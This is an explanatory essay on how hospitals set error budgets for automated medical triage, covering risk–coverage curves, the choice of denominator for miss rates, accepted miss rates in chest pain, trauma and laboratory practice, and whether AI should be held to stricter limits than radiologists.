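# Error budgets for automated medical triage: how clinicians decide what AI may settle without review

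## Automated triage, its errors and the risk–coverage curve

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, or by whether they need any. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, as do radiologists when they choose which scan to open next. Software now does some of this sorting. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 87 AI triage products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for radiology over the past decade.

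Triage software typically gives each case a score, and the people who run it decide which of three actions follows from each level of the score. The software can *release* a case, which settles it as needing no further attention without a clinician looking at it. It can *flag* a case for urgent human attention because the score suggests an abnormality, or *defer* it to a clinician because the score is inconclusive. Release is *autonomous*, meaning that the software acts on the case without a clinician's approval of that case.

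The share of all cases that the software settles without human review is its *coverage*. Hospitals want high coverage because clinicians' time is short, but each additional case settled this way could be a *miss*, where the software releases a patient who has the condition. An *error budget* is the largest rate or number of errors that those responsible will tolerate among the cases settled without human review. The term comes from engineering, and few clinical documents use it. Researchers often measure the tradeoff between coverage and error without setting a limit, or set one at a round number for illustration.

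### Reordering a queue and removing cases from it

The radiology products in that count of 87 do not release any patient from clinician review. The US regulation that defines them, 21 CFR 892.2080, covers software that "does not remove cases from a reading queue" (text from FindLaw). The Federal Register (2020) gives the same definition, under which the standard of care remains the default for every case. Some products do not even reorder the queue. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage marks chest X-rays that may show fluid around a lung or air that has escaped into the chest, but it leaves the queue order unchanged, according to the FDA summary hosted by Innolitics.

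When software only reorders a queue, a miss causes a delay. Mastrianni and colleagues built a model of the queue that can be used to estimate its length. Images arrive at random, one radiologist reads them, and the images the software flags go to the front. In their simplest scenario, the software looks for large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major artery in the brain, on one type of CT scan. That type makes up 30% of the images, and 12.5% of those scans show a blockage. The software flags 92.4% of the scans with a blockage and correctly leaves 91.4% of the others unflagged, the averages for 12 cleared products. Each image takes 30 minutes to read, and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time.

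With those values, the paper's waiting-time formula gives an average wait of about 25 minutes for flagged patients and about 126 minutes for everyone else, assuming the radiologist finishes the current image before turning to a flagged one. Without the software, everyone would wait 120 minutes on average. So a stroke patient whom the software misses waits about 100 minutes longer than one it flags, but only about six minutes longer than without the software. Patients with other urgent conditions that the software does not look for, such as bleeding beneath the skull, also wait about six minutes longer. That delay grows with false alarms. In the paper's simulations, the delay for patients with bleeding stayed under about 15 minutes at the setting that helped stroke patients most, and rose to about 50 minutes as the software flagged more and more healthy people.

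Data from a working hospital give a similar picture of modest stakes. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, at one academic medical center before and after it installed triage software. For scans that did show a clot, the average time to a first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours. At nights and weekends it fell by under three minutes, a difference that chance could easily produce. Their explanation is the length of the queue: when few scans are waiting, it hardly matters which goes first. (The comparison is a simple before-and-after one, and the authors had to discard 5,327 further scans whose recorded times were impossible.)

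In all of this a radiologist eventually opens every image. Barring the reader's own mistakes, the miss comes to light within hours.

Release removes that backstop. If the software releases an X-ray with a tumor on it, no one is due to look at the image again, and the hospital may learn of the error only when the patient comes back with symptoms, or never. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) use the term "silent" failure for a wrong answer with a confidence score high enough for the system to accept it. A hospital has to estimate silent failures beforehand, on cases whose true answers it already knows, or look for them afterwards, because it cannot count them by waiting for complaints. Triage in which software releases the patients it scores as normal is called *rule-out* triage.

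### Counting the misses

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs rule-out software on 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 2,000 are abnormal. The *prevalence*, the share of tested patients who have the condition, is 20%. The hospital picks a threshold, and the software releases every X-ray that scores below it. A threshold, together with the coverage and error rates it produces, is an *operating point*. This one is labeled point A.

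*Sensitivity* is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software catches, which is 99% at point A. *Specificity* is the share of normal X-rays that it correctly labels as normal, here 28%. The software therefore releases 20 of the 2,000 abnormal X-rays and 2,240 of the 8,000 normal ones. In total, it releases 2,260 of the 10,000 X-rays, a coverage of 22.6%.

The 20 misses give two error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of the 2,000 patients with an abnormality whom the software missed. It is 1% here and always equals one minus the sensitivity. The *released-case error rate* is the share of the 2,260 patients released by the software who have an abnormality, which is 0.9%. Medical papers usually report its complement, the negative predictive value. The two rates are close at point A only by coincidence.

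Neither sensitivity nor specificity is of much use alone. Software that clears no patients without review has a sensitivity of 100% but saves no work. Mastrianni and colleagues represent having no software as a device that labels every image negative, which gives it a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%. If the device is only used to reorder the queue, it does no harm because the radiologist still reads every image, in order of arrival, but a rule-out system with the same sensitivity and specificity would send every sick patient home.

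The hospital then raises the threshold to save more work. At point B, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 50%. The software releases 4,100 X-rays, including 100 misses, so coverage is 41% and the released-case error rate is 2.4%. The error rate is higher among the *additional* releases. Moving from A to B releases 1,840 more X-rays and adds 80 misses, an error rate of 4.3%, or one more miss for every 23 X-rays that a radiologist no longer has to read. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a miss and the value of a radiologist's time, neither of which these rates measure.

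### Drawing the curve

Points A and B lie on the *risk–coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among automatically settled cases against the share of cases settled. The curve comes from ranking cases by the software's confidence, highest first, and calculating the error rate when the software settles only the top 1%, then the top 2%, and so on up to 100%. In rule-out triage, the ranking runs from the least suspicious image to the most suspicious, and the vertical axis shows the released-case error rate.

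El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), who formalized the tradeoff between risk and coverage in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The second, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best possible rule for rejecting cases, which in triage means handing them to a human, and derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

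*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. A wrong answer costs 1, rejecting a case and passing it to a clinician costs *c*, and *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease. The rule answers "ill" if *p* is above 1 − *c*, answers "well" if *p* is below *c*, and rejects anything in between. Releasing the patient has an expected cost of *p*, so it has a lower expected cost than rejection exactly when *p* is smaller than *c*. With *c* at 0.2, the software would release patients whose probability of disease is under 20%, flag those above 80%, and defer the rest. A medical version would need different costs for the two kinds of mistake, since a needless flag and a missed cancer do different amounts of harm.

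Chow's rule is optimal when the probability *p* is exact, but a trained model only estimates it. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on remote-sensing images. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also describes the rule as inappropriate for scores estimated from data. A hospital that releases a patient because the model gives a 2% probability of disease is therefore relying on an estimate that may be wrong. It is safer to measure the risk–coverage curve on cases with known answers.

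El-Yaniv and Wiener's definitions make clear what there is to measure. They treat the system as a pair. One function, *f*, gives an answer for each case. Another, *g*, equals 1 if the system accepts the case and 0 if it rejects it. Write *X* for the case, *Y* for the true answer, *ℓ* for the loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) and E for the average over the population. Then:

Coverage: Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

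Selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

*Selective risk* is the average loss on the accepted cases alone, because the division by coverage leaves the rejected cases out. On a finite test set both become simple counts, as in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by models that can abstain. If *N* is the number of cases and *n*(τ) the number whose confidence reaches the threshold τ:

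Coverage at τ = n(τ) / N

Selective risk at τ = (errors among those n(τ) cases) / n(τ)

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the zero-error end of the risk–coverage curve in a setting with no noise, where a perfect classifier exists in principle. They showed that a system choosing from a finite list of candidate rules can guarantee zero errors and still accept a good share of cases, and that this share rises with the number of training examples. In general, though, no such guarantee exists. For linear classifiers, which are among the simplest kinds, they constructed a distribution of cases on which any system certain never to err must reject every case, although more favorable distributions allow better results. A hospital that insists on no misses should therefore be ready for software that releases very few patients, perhaps none.

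The curve can be read in two ways. One is to fix the coverage and look up the error, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* does when it reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The other, which is how an error budget works, is to fix the largest acceptable error and look up the coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this measure, "coverage at target risk", for identifying molecules from their mass spectra. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of limiting error to 2% and getting as much coverage as possible. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), with a procedure that uses a sample of cases to pick a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

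Overall accuracy, which most benchmarks report, is only the right-hand end of the curve, where the software settles every case. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from clinical audit. Sixteen AI systems read patient records and answered questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and the less confident answers went to a clinician. Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach the study's target of 76% accuracy for software and clinician together, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

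Two systems can have the same error rate but differ considerably in how well their confidence identifies their wrong answers. The 76% is a success rate over all cases, including those the clinician handled, so it cannot be used as a limit on selective risk. It is also far below what a hospital would accept for releasing patients.

### The area under the curve

To compare many systems by a single number, researchers usually use the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this area as the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, or the error to expect if the coverage were chosen at random.

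No hospital chooses its coverage that way. In the X-ray example, a hospital might consider only coverage from 20% to 40%, so the software's performance at 90% would be irrelevant to deciding whether to use it. Two systems can have the same area even though one is much safer at 20%.

The average also weights individual errors unevenly. An error on the most confident case counts at every level of coverage, and it counts most at the lowest levels, where few cases are settled. With 10,000 cases, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error in 5,000th place. Traub and colleagues found that this distorts comparisons in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method that scored better on area had lower accuracy and ranked its own errors less well. A handful of very confident errors caused this result, and they were on photographs that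 were ambiguous or mislabeled.

They propose dividing the errors by all cases instead of by the accepted ones, which cuts the ratio between first and 5,000th place from 14 to about 2. In a comparison of 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, this changed the top three methods on five of the six. Their measure still averages over every threshold, however. It is a tool for developing methods, and for a system in use they recommend looking at a fixed operating point. If a hospital releases the 2,260 least suspicious X-rays without review, a miss ranked first does the same harm as one ranked 2,000th. An error ranked 5,000th does none, because a radiologist reads that image.

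A low area can also simply mean that the condition is rare. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, trained language models on hospital notes to predict, among other outcomes, whether a patient would die within seven days of discharge. Only 0.88% did. A program that predicted survival for everybody and ranked the patients at random would be wrong on about 0.88% of patients at every coverage, for an area of about 0.009. They report areas from 0.002 to 0.009 for this task. Their own method, at 0.002, clearly beats the random ranking, while the ordinary trained model they started from, at 0.008, barely does, at least by this measure.

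The area under the risk–coverage curve, as usually calculated, also counts all errors equally, so labeling a healthy patient ill counts as much as labeling a dying patient well. Other summary figures also leave the threshold unspecified. The FDA's classification page for radiology triage software mentions an area above 95%, which conventionally means the area under the curve of sensitivity against false alarms. That area measures how well the software ranks images, but it doesn't limit misses because it doesn't set a threshold.

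### One percent of what

Suppose the hospital in the invented example uses its software, still set to point A, at a screening clinic where only 5% of X-rays are abnormal. Of 10,000 X-rays, 500 are abnormal, and the software misses five of them. It also releases 2,660 of the 9,500 normal ones. The miss rate is still 1%, but the released-case error rate has dropped from 0.9% to 0.2%. It dropped because a smaller share of the X-rays are abnormal, not because the software has improved.

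| Operating point | Prevalence | Misses | Released | Coverage | Miss rate | Released-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 | 2,260 | 22.6% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 20% | 100 | 4,100 | 41% | 5% | 2.4% |
| A | 5% | 5 | 2,665 | 26.7% | 1% | 0.2% |
| B | 5% | 25 | 4,775 | 47.8% | 5% | 0.5% |

With π for prevalence, the dependence is:

Released-case error rate = π(1 − sensitivity) / [π(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) · specificity]

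The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are fixed. Clinics cannot rely on this assumption, because a group in which disease is less common often also has milder cases, which are harder to detect.

If the hospital adopts a budget of "1% error", whether point B is within it depends on which patients the 1% refers to. At 20% prevalence, point B exceeds the budget if the 1% refers to patients with an abnormality (the rate is 5%) or to released patients (2.4%). It exactly meets the budget if the 1% refers to everyone tested, because 100 misses in 10,000 is 1%. At the screening clinic, point B is also within the budget if the 1% refers to released patients (0.5%), but it still releases one in every 20 people whose X-ray is abnormal.

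Published figures also depend on the denominator. In Thompson and colleagues' study, the 1,683 scans with a clot were 15.0% of the CT scans that the software was built to examine, but 0.319% of the 527,234 images of all kinds read by the radiologists who handled those scans. The software's false alarm rate was 10.1% on the manufacturer's test scans, and Thompson and colleagues recalculated it as 0.206% for the whole queue. Wang and colleagues also use more than one denominator. They plot missed deaths per 1,000 automatically handled patients and report a "false reassurance rate", the share of patients with the bad outcome to whom the model gave both a low risk and a low uncertainty, but they set no limit on either measure.

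An error budget is therefore meaningful only if whoever sets it names the denominator. A limit on the miss rate caps an ill patient's chance of being missed, whatever the prevalence. A limit on the released-case error rate caps the chance that a released patient is ill. This limit needs to be stated with the prevalence, because the same threshold can meet it at a screening clinic and exceed it in an emergency department.

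## How much error medicine already accepts

Doctors were sending patients home with some known risk of error long before software began scoring patients. In a few fields they have quantified that risk, and developers of AI triage now use some of those figures. Some figures are based on a calculation of harms, and others on little more than a vote.

### Chest pain and the 1% rule

When a patient has chest pain but reassuring first tests, an emergency physician must decide whether to discharge them or test further. Some discharged patients will have a *major adverse cardiac event* within 30 days, usually a heart attack and less often a cardiac arrest or death. In *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) asked clinicians how much of this risk they would tolerate. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) reports that 82% of the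 1,029 emergency physicians surveyed would accept a risk of at most 1%. ACEP calls this limit arbitrary.

ACEP presents that answer alongside a better-supported figure, the *test threshold*, which is the probability of disease below which a workup does the patient more harm than good. For suspected cardiac chest pain, the estimate is about 2%, so testing a patient with a 1.5% risk would do harm on balance. But the two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because a test threshold applies to each patient, while a miss rate is usually an average over all discharged patients. If a hospital discharged everyone below 2%, those patients would have an average risk under 2%, possibly close to 1%.

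In 2018 ACEP recommended accepting a miss rate of 1% to 2% for major adverse cardiac events, but the recommendation seems to have changed few minds. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, polled people attending an emergency medicine conference in 2021. Half of the 126 participants would accept only 0.01% to 0.1%, and 31% were comfortable with ACEP's range. At the same conference in 2018, before the recommendation, 47% had wanted a rate below 0.1%. The sample is small and self-selected (2,187 people watched the conference online), and the researchers concede that the word "missed" may have made respondents think of lawsuits.

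No standard scoring system could satisfy the stricter half. Samuels and colleagues list the usual ones, and patients they class as low risk still have a 0.4% to 1.7% chance of an event. The events also vary in severity. In one validation study, 58% were procedures to reopen or bypass an artery, rather than deaths or heart attacks.

Fear of blame probably explains some of the caution. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), physicians said they would not have admitted the patient in 29% of cases if there had been an agreed acceptable miss rate of 1% to 2%. Nobody observed them acting on that stated intention, but it suggests that doctors without an explicit error budget hold themselves to a stricter, private one and admit more patients as a result. Hospital stays carry their own risks. Samuels and colleagues cite a US government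 estimate that 4% of inpatients catch at least one infection in the hospital.

The error rates doctors say they accept can also be far from their actual rates. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports that Dutch general practitioners accept missing between 0.1% and 1.0% of acute coronary syndromes, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Published estimates of the actual miss rate in general practice range from 0.7% to 2% during office hours, and one Dutch study of 298 patients that included out-of-hours clinics found a rate of 8.2%.

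### From a survey answer to a specification

The usual safety benchmark for a test that rules out heart attacks is a sensitivity of at least 99%. Kavsak, Hewitt and colleagues (2021) trace this benchmark to the survey by Than and colleagues, in which physicians said they would accept a miss rate of 1% (*Diagnostic Performance of Serial High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin Measurements in the Emergency Setting*).

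The denominator can change in that step. The physicians' 1% was a limit on the released-case error rate, whereas a sensitivity of 99% limits the miss rate to 1%. The second limit is tighter whenever a test releases more patients than are ill, as is normal in an emergency department. Other researchers have proposed a negative predictive value of at least 99.5%, which allows one miss in 200 released patients.

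Kavsak and colleagues tested three published rules against these benchmarks at three hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario. The rules use troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, measured in two blood samples taken some hours apart. The treating physicians never saw the results, and the researchers counted heart attacks and deaths over the next 30 days. One group was 2,966 patients who had come to the emergency department for any reason and had two troponin results. The other was 935 patients with symptoms that suggested a heart problem.

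None of the rules reached 99% sensitivity in either group. The best, COMPASS-MI, reached 97.8% and 98.6%, although the same cutoffs had given 99.0% in the data used to develop it. In the smaller group, it released two of the 146 patients who went on to have a heart attack or die, and it would have passed if it had released only one. The 95% confidence interval for that group runs from 95.1% to 99.8%, so with a study of this size it is hard to distinguish a rule that meets the limit from one that misses several times as many patients as the limit allows.

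AI developers have adopted the same 99% target. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates the probability of a heart attack from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The model's developers in South Korea had aimed for 99% sensitivity when they set the release threshold at a 2% probability. Champetier and colleagues applied that threshold unchanged to stored tracings from two groups of European patients, APACE and APACE-Light, and sensitivity fell to 97.6% and 97.5%.

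| Rule and patients | Coverage | Misses | Released-case error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-STEACS (troponin), all emergency patients | 48% | about 57 | 4.0% | about 12.5% |
| COMPASS-MI (troponin), all emergency patients | 24% | 10 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| COMPASS-MI (troponin), cardiac symptoms | 36% | 2 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| AI-ECG, APACE | 14% | 23 | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| AI-ECG, APACE-Light | 19% | 34 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

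(Some of these figures follow by arithmetic from the published counts. The troponin rows count heart attacks and deaths within 30 days, while the AI rows count heart attacks diagnosed at the visit.)

In the group with cardiac symptoms, COMPASS-MI would meet a budget of 1% of released patients but not a budget of 1% of ill patients. The ECG model fails both. When Champetier and colleagues tried lower thresholds, they found none at which sensitivity and negative predictive value both exceeded 99%. They suggested that a hospital might consider 97.5% safe enough, since the model caught more than 99% of the most dangerous heart attacks. They also suggested that the tradeoff depends on "local risk tolerance". That may be right, but the developers had borrowed an explicit limit, and it became negotiable once the software failed to meet it.

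An alternative is to hold the error rate roughly constant and compare how much work each method saves. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* describes CoDE-ACS, a model that combines troponin with age, sex and other clinical details. In data from 10,286 patients, it put 61% in the low-probability group on arrival, compared with 27% for fixed troponin cutoffs, with a similar negative predictive value.

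### Clots, crashes, blood tests and smears

The test threshold for pulmonary embolism comes from a calculation rather than a poll. In the early 2000s Jeffrey Kline, who also co-wrote the 2013 survey, and his colleagues put it at just under 2%. When the chance of a clot is lower than that, the scan's radiation and contrast dye, together with blood thinners given for clots that don't exist, do more harm than the few clots that would go untreated. The group then devised an eight-item bedside checklist known as PERC. If a doctor already thinks a clot unlikely and all eight answers are reassuring, the patient needs no blood test or scan. This error budget applies to released patients, and anyone who disputes it can challenge the inputs to the calculation.

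Trauma surgeons set separate limits for two kinds of triage mistake. *Under-triage* takes a severely injured person to a hospital without a trauma center, and *over-triage* takes a lightly injured person to one with a trauma center. The American College of Surgeons has long aimed for under-triage of no more than about 5%, while tolerating over-triage of roughly 25% to 35%. These limits are based on expert consensus that a missed severe injury can kill, whereas a needless trip uses up beds and staff time. Suppose ambulance crews attend 100 severely injured people and take 95 of them to the trauma center. If 35% of arrivals there have only light injuries, about 51 people made the trip needlessly, or about ten for each of the five severe injuries missed.

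Even these targets depend on the denominator. Ambulance services usually measure under-triage as a share of severely injured patients, which is a miss rate. Many trauma centers, when auditing whether they should have called the full trauma team, instead divide by all patients for whom they didn't call it. That is closer to a released-case error rate, and it will look lower where most patients have minor injuries.

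Clinical laboratories have gone furthest in releasing results without human review. Under *autoverification*, software sends a result to the patient's record if it passes a list of rules. The analyzer must have raised no warning, the latest quality-control sample must have given the expected result, and the value must lie within set limits and not differ too much from the patient's previous value. A technologist reviews any result that fails a rule. Each laboratory sets its own limits and tests the rules before relying on them.

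Behind the rules stands a limit on the measurement itself, the *total allowable error*, which is the largest acceptable gap between the reported value and the true one. Regulators set some of these limits for the proficiency tests that laboratories have to pass. Specialists derive others from how much a substance naturally varies within a healthy person, on the reasoning that a smaller error would be lost in that variation. A common check is:

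|bias| + 1.65 × standard deviation ≤ total allowable error

If a method reads 2% too high on average and its random error has a standard deviation of 3%, the left side comes to about 7%, which is within a limit of 10%. With the factor 1.65, about 5% of results have errors larger than the left side in the direction of the bias, so a method that barely passes will exceed the limit about one time in 20.

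Neither part of this carries over directly to triage. Total allowable error limits the size of an error in a number, not how many patients are harmed. An autoverified result also still reaches the doctor who ordered it, who may notice that a potassium level makes no sense for that patient, while a released chest X-ray has no such reader.

The nearest precedent for releasing results without review is a machine that read Pap smears, slides of cervical cells examined for early signs of cancer. In 1998 the FDA approved the AutoPap Primary Screening System to rank slides and set aside up to 25% of them as needing no further review. Cytotechnologists, the staff who normally examine every slide, read the rest. The FDA set an explicit limit on the share of slides set aside, but not on the error rate. For accuracy, it relied on a comparison in which laboratories found abnormal slides at least as well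 with the machine as with their ordinary methods. The cap is easy to enforce because a laboratory can count the slides it sets aside, though not the cancers on them. The cap alone does not limit misses, which would rise if the machine's ranking got worse.

### How often radiologists miss things

AutoPap's approval depended on knowing how well people already did the job, and that baseline is hard to establish for radiology. The usual estimate is that radiologists miss findings in 3% to 5% of their day-to-day work. But Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, looked for missed findings in 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals and confirmed only 35 (0.14%).

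Their method explains much of the difference. Software analyzed each X-ray and the radiologist's written report separately, then flagged 5,289 cases in which the two seemed to disagree. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor reviewed these for an average of about three seconds each and kept 47. Radiologists at the two hospitals then confirmed 35 of them. Nobody looked again at the other 79% of X-rays, so any finding missed by both the radiologist and the software stayed hidden. The software checked for only a short list of findings, such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs, and could not detect cases in which a radiologist had seen a tumor but called it harmless.

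Topff and colleagues also defined a missed finding narrowly, counting it only if it could change the patient's treatment and lead to harm, whereas a discrepancy rate may include any disagreement between two readers. They cite disagreement rates of 1% to 3% between radiologists for an everyday mix of cases. Two earlier studies with AI found relevant abnormalities in 2.4% and 11.3% of X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal.

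Case mix also affects the error rate. The rate of confirmed misses was 0.1% at the general hospital, where about 70% of reports were normal, and 0.3% at the cancer center, where about half were. Some of the remaining variation again comes from the choice of denominator. The general hospital's 15 missed nodules and masses were 0.08% of its X-rays, but 2.6% of all the nodules and masses found there. Someone comparing AI with "the human error rate" could quote either figure.

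In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023) set out to test the 3% to 5% estimate from earlier literature. They used software to recheck about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans at one English hospital trust, and two senior radiologists reviewed what it flagged. Rates of missed findings ranged from 0.02% for rib fractures to 0.92% for emphysema, and the researchers concluded that radiologists miss far less than people generally assume.

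That conclusion is too strong, because each of those rates covers one condition, while the 3% to 5% covers everything a radiologist might miss. Adding up the four conditions on CT gives 61 missed findings in 3,142 scans, or 1.9%. At the settings used, the software would also detect only 50% to 65% of abnormalities. A rough correction for this raises the figure to about 3.6%, which is within the range. The correction could still be too small, since findings that radiologists miss are probably harder than average for software too. However, Bhatia and colleagues judged none of the missed findings clinically significant, so the error rate again depends heavily on how an error is defined.

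So 0.14% is closer to a minimum for serious oversights than to an error rate for radiologists, and 3% to 5% includes many disagreements that would never have affected a patient. Comparing radiologists with an AI system that releases X-rays requires the same reviewers to look for the same kinds of error in both. Radiologists can do poorly when researchers search thoroughly for errors. Topff and colleagues cite one evaluation in which radiologists' reports identified only 72.3% of abnormal chest X-rays.

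### A stricter standard for AI

Even with a reliable measure of human error, a hospital would have to decide whether software may err as often as people do. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe facing this question unexpectedly. Their radiology department in Copenhagen had started using AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis on X-rays and direct patients to treatment without immediate supervision, and the software misdiagnosed the first patient. The team had spent almost a year planning the workflow but had never decided how many errors it would accept.

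At a morning conference in February 2022, researchers used an anonymous phone poll to ask staff what error rate was acceptable for radiologists and reporting radiographers assessing knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate was acceptable for AI. The 45 people who answered both questions included secretaries and administrators. After the researchers excluded one outlier, who had allowed humans 30% and AI 80%, the mean acceptable rate was 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Including the outlier raises the averages to 11.7% for humans and about 8.4% for AI, which narrows the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points.

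The poll was small and limited to one department, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Opinions on AI varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points around a mean of 6.8%. In earlier tests against experts, human readers had erred on 10% to 14% of such X-rays and this software on 13%. The staff's limit for humans roughly matched their colleagues' actual error rates. Their limit for AI would have ruled out both the software the department had just installed and most of their colleagues.

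Patients seem to share the instinct, at least when an interviewer raises it. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much readier to forgive a radiologist than an AI system for missing a cancer, because they saw mistakes as human and most expected technology not to make them. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by AI*, a study of people with an eye disease, instead asked participants to rank combinations of features, so they had to trade one against another. They cared much more about the error rate and whether the decision was checked than about whether a human or an AI system made it, and they hardly minded whether the checker was human. The double standard may therefore depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

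There are better arguments than instinct for being strict with AI. Two of the Swedish women pointed out that an AI system's mistakes are systematic, while one radiologist having a bad day can miss only a limited number of cancers. Lenskjold and colleagues similarly note that a "locked" algorithm gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. If two radiologists each miss 10% of tumors independently, both miss the same tumor only 1% of the time, but software that misses 10% will still miss 10% when run twice. Real pairs of radiologists fall somewhere in between, since a faint tumor is hard for everybody to see.

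The ECG model illustrates how errors can be correlated. Women were 36% of the patients Champetier and colleagues studied but 32 of the 57 (56%) whose heart attacks the model missed, though the numbers are small. More than half of the missed heart attacks were of a type in which the heart's demand for oxygen exceeds its supply without a new blockage. That type made up about 5% of heart attacks in the Korean development data and about 20% in Europe. A hospital that checked only the overall rate would not see these patterns, and lowering the overall limit from 2.5% to 1% would not necessarily protect the patients who bear most of the risk. Correlated errors are a reason to set limits for particular groups of patients and to distrust a rate measured elsewhere.

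Scale alone is a weaker argument. Software that reads a million X-rays with a 1% miss rate will miss more than any single radiologist could, but a thousand radiologists with the same miss rate would miss about as many across the same million. Scale does let errors spread faster, because a faulty update can reach every hospital before anyone notices.

Accountability is harder to quantify. Bhatia and colleagues say that a radiologist should always review the images because the radiologist is legally responsible. If that is the objection, lowering the error rate from 5% to 0.5% doesn't resolve it, since someone must still answer for each patient who is missed. The objection is then either to any release without review or to release without the hospital or the manufacturer accepting liability.

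A stricter limit for software would also harm some patients. Suppose new software misreads 8% of knee X-rays in a department whose radiologists misread 11%. Under the Copenhagen staff's limits, the department would reject the software and keep having radiologists read the X-rays, resulting in 30 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Those radiologists would also have less time for the CT and MRI scans that need them more, and other patients would wait longer. Lenskjold and colleagues also ask whether software slightly less accurate than people might be worth having if it relieved a short-staffed department. They end by answering the question in their title with "not necessarily".

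Clinicians also make errors that go unnoticed. When a radiologist reports an X-ray as normal, usually no one looks at it again, and the 35 misses in the Dutch hospitals were found only because researchers ran software over old images. A stricter limit for AI is easiest to defend at the start, when its error rate in a given hospital has to be guessed from other hospitals' patients. The ECG model's miss rate rose from an intended 1% to about 2.5% when the model moved from South Korea to Europe, and a hospital that had allowed for some increase would have been less surprised.

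## Weighing a missed case against a clinician's time

The 1% limit for chest pain came from a survey. A hospital can also calculate a limit, as Kline's group did for pulmonary embolism. For triage, the calculation would compare the harm of a missed case with the clinician time needed to prevent it.

### From treating a patient to reviewing a case

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two cutoff probabilities for a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower cutoff, treats without further testing if it is above the upper one, and otherwise orders a test and acts on the result. The test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. A National Academies Press volume describes a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test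 and 76% after a normal one, and many physicians would skip that test.

Triage software that releases, defers and flags has the same structure, with the clinician's review in place of the test. The release threshold follows from the simplest form of the model, which has one cutoff and no test. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it as:

Threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

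*B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If *B* is nine times *H*, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 10%.

Now replace "treat" with "send to a clinician". Let *c* be the cost of one review and *L* the cost of a miss, in the same unit. If the clinician never makes a mistake, reviewing an ill patient gains *L* − *c* and reviewing a healthy one wastes *c*. The formula then reduces to a simple rule, where *p* is the patient's probability of disease:

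Release if p < c / L

This is Chow's rule with a wrong release given a weight of *L* instead of 1. Chow (1957), who was designing a machine to read printed characters, also assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. If a hospital considers a miss as bad as 100 wasted reviews, it should release patients whose probability of disease is under 1%.

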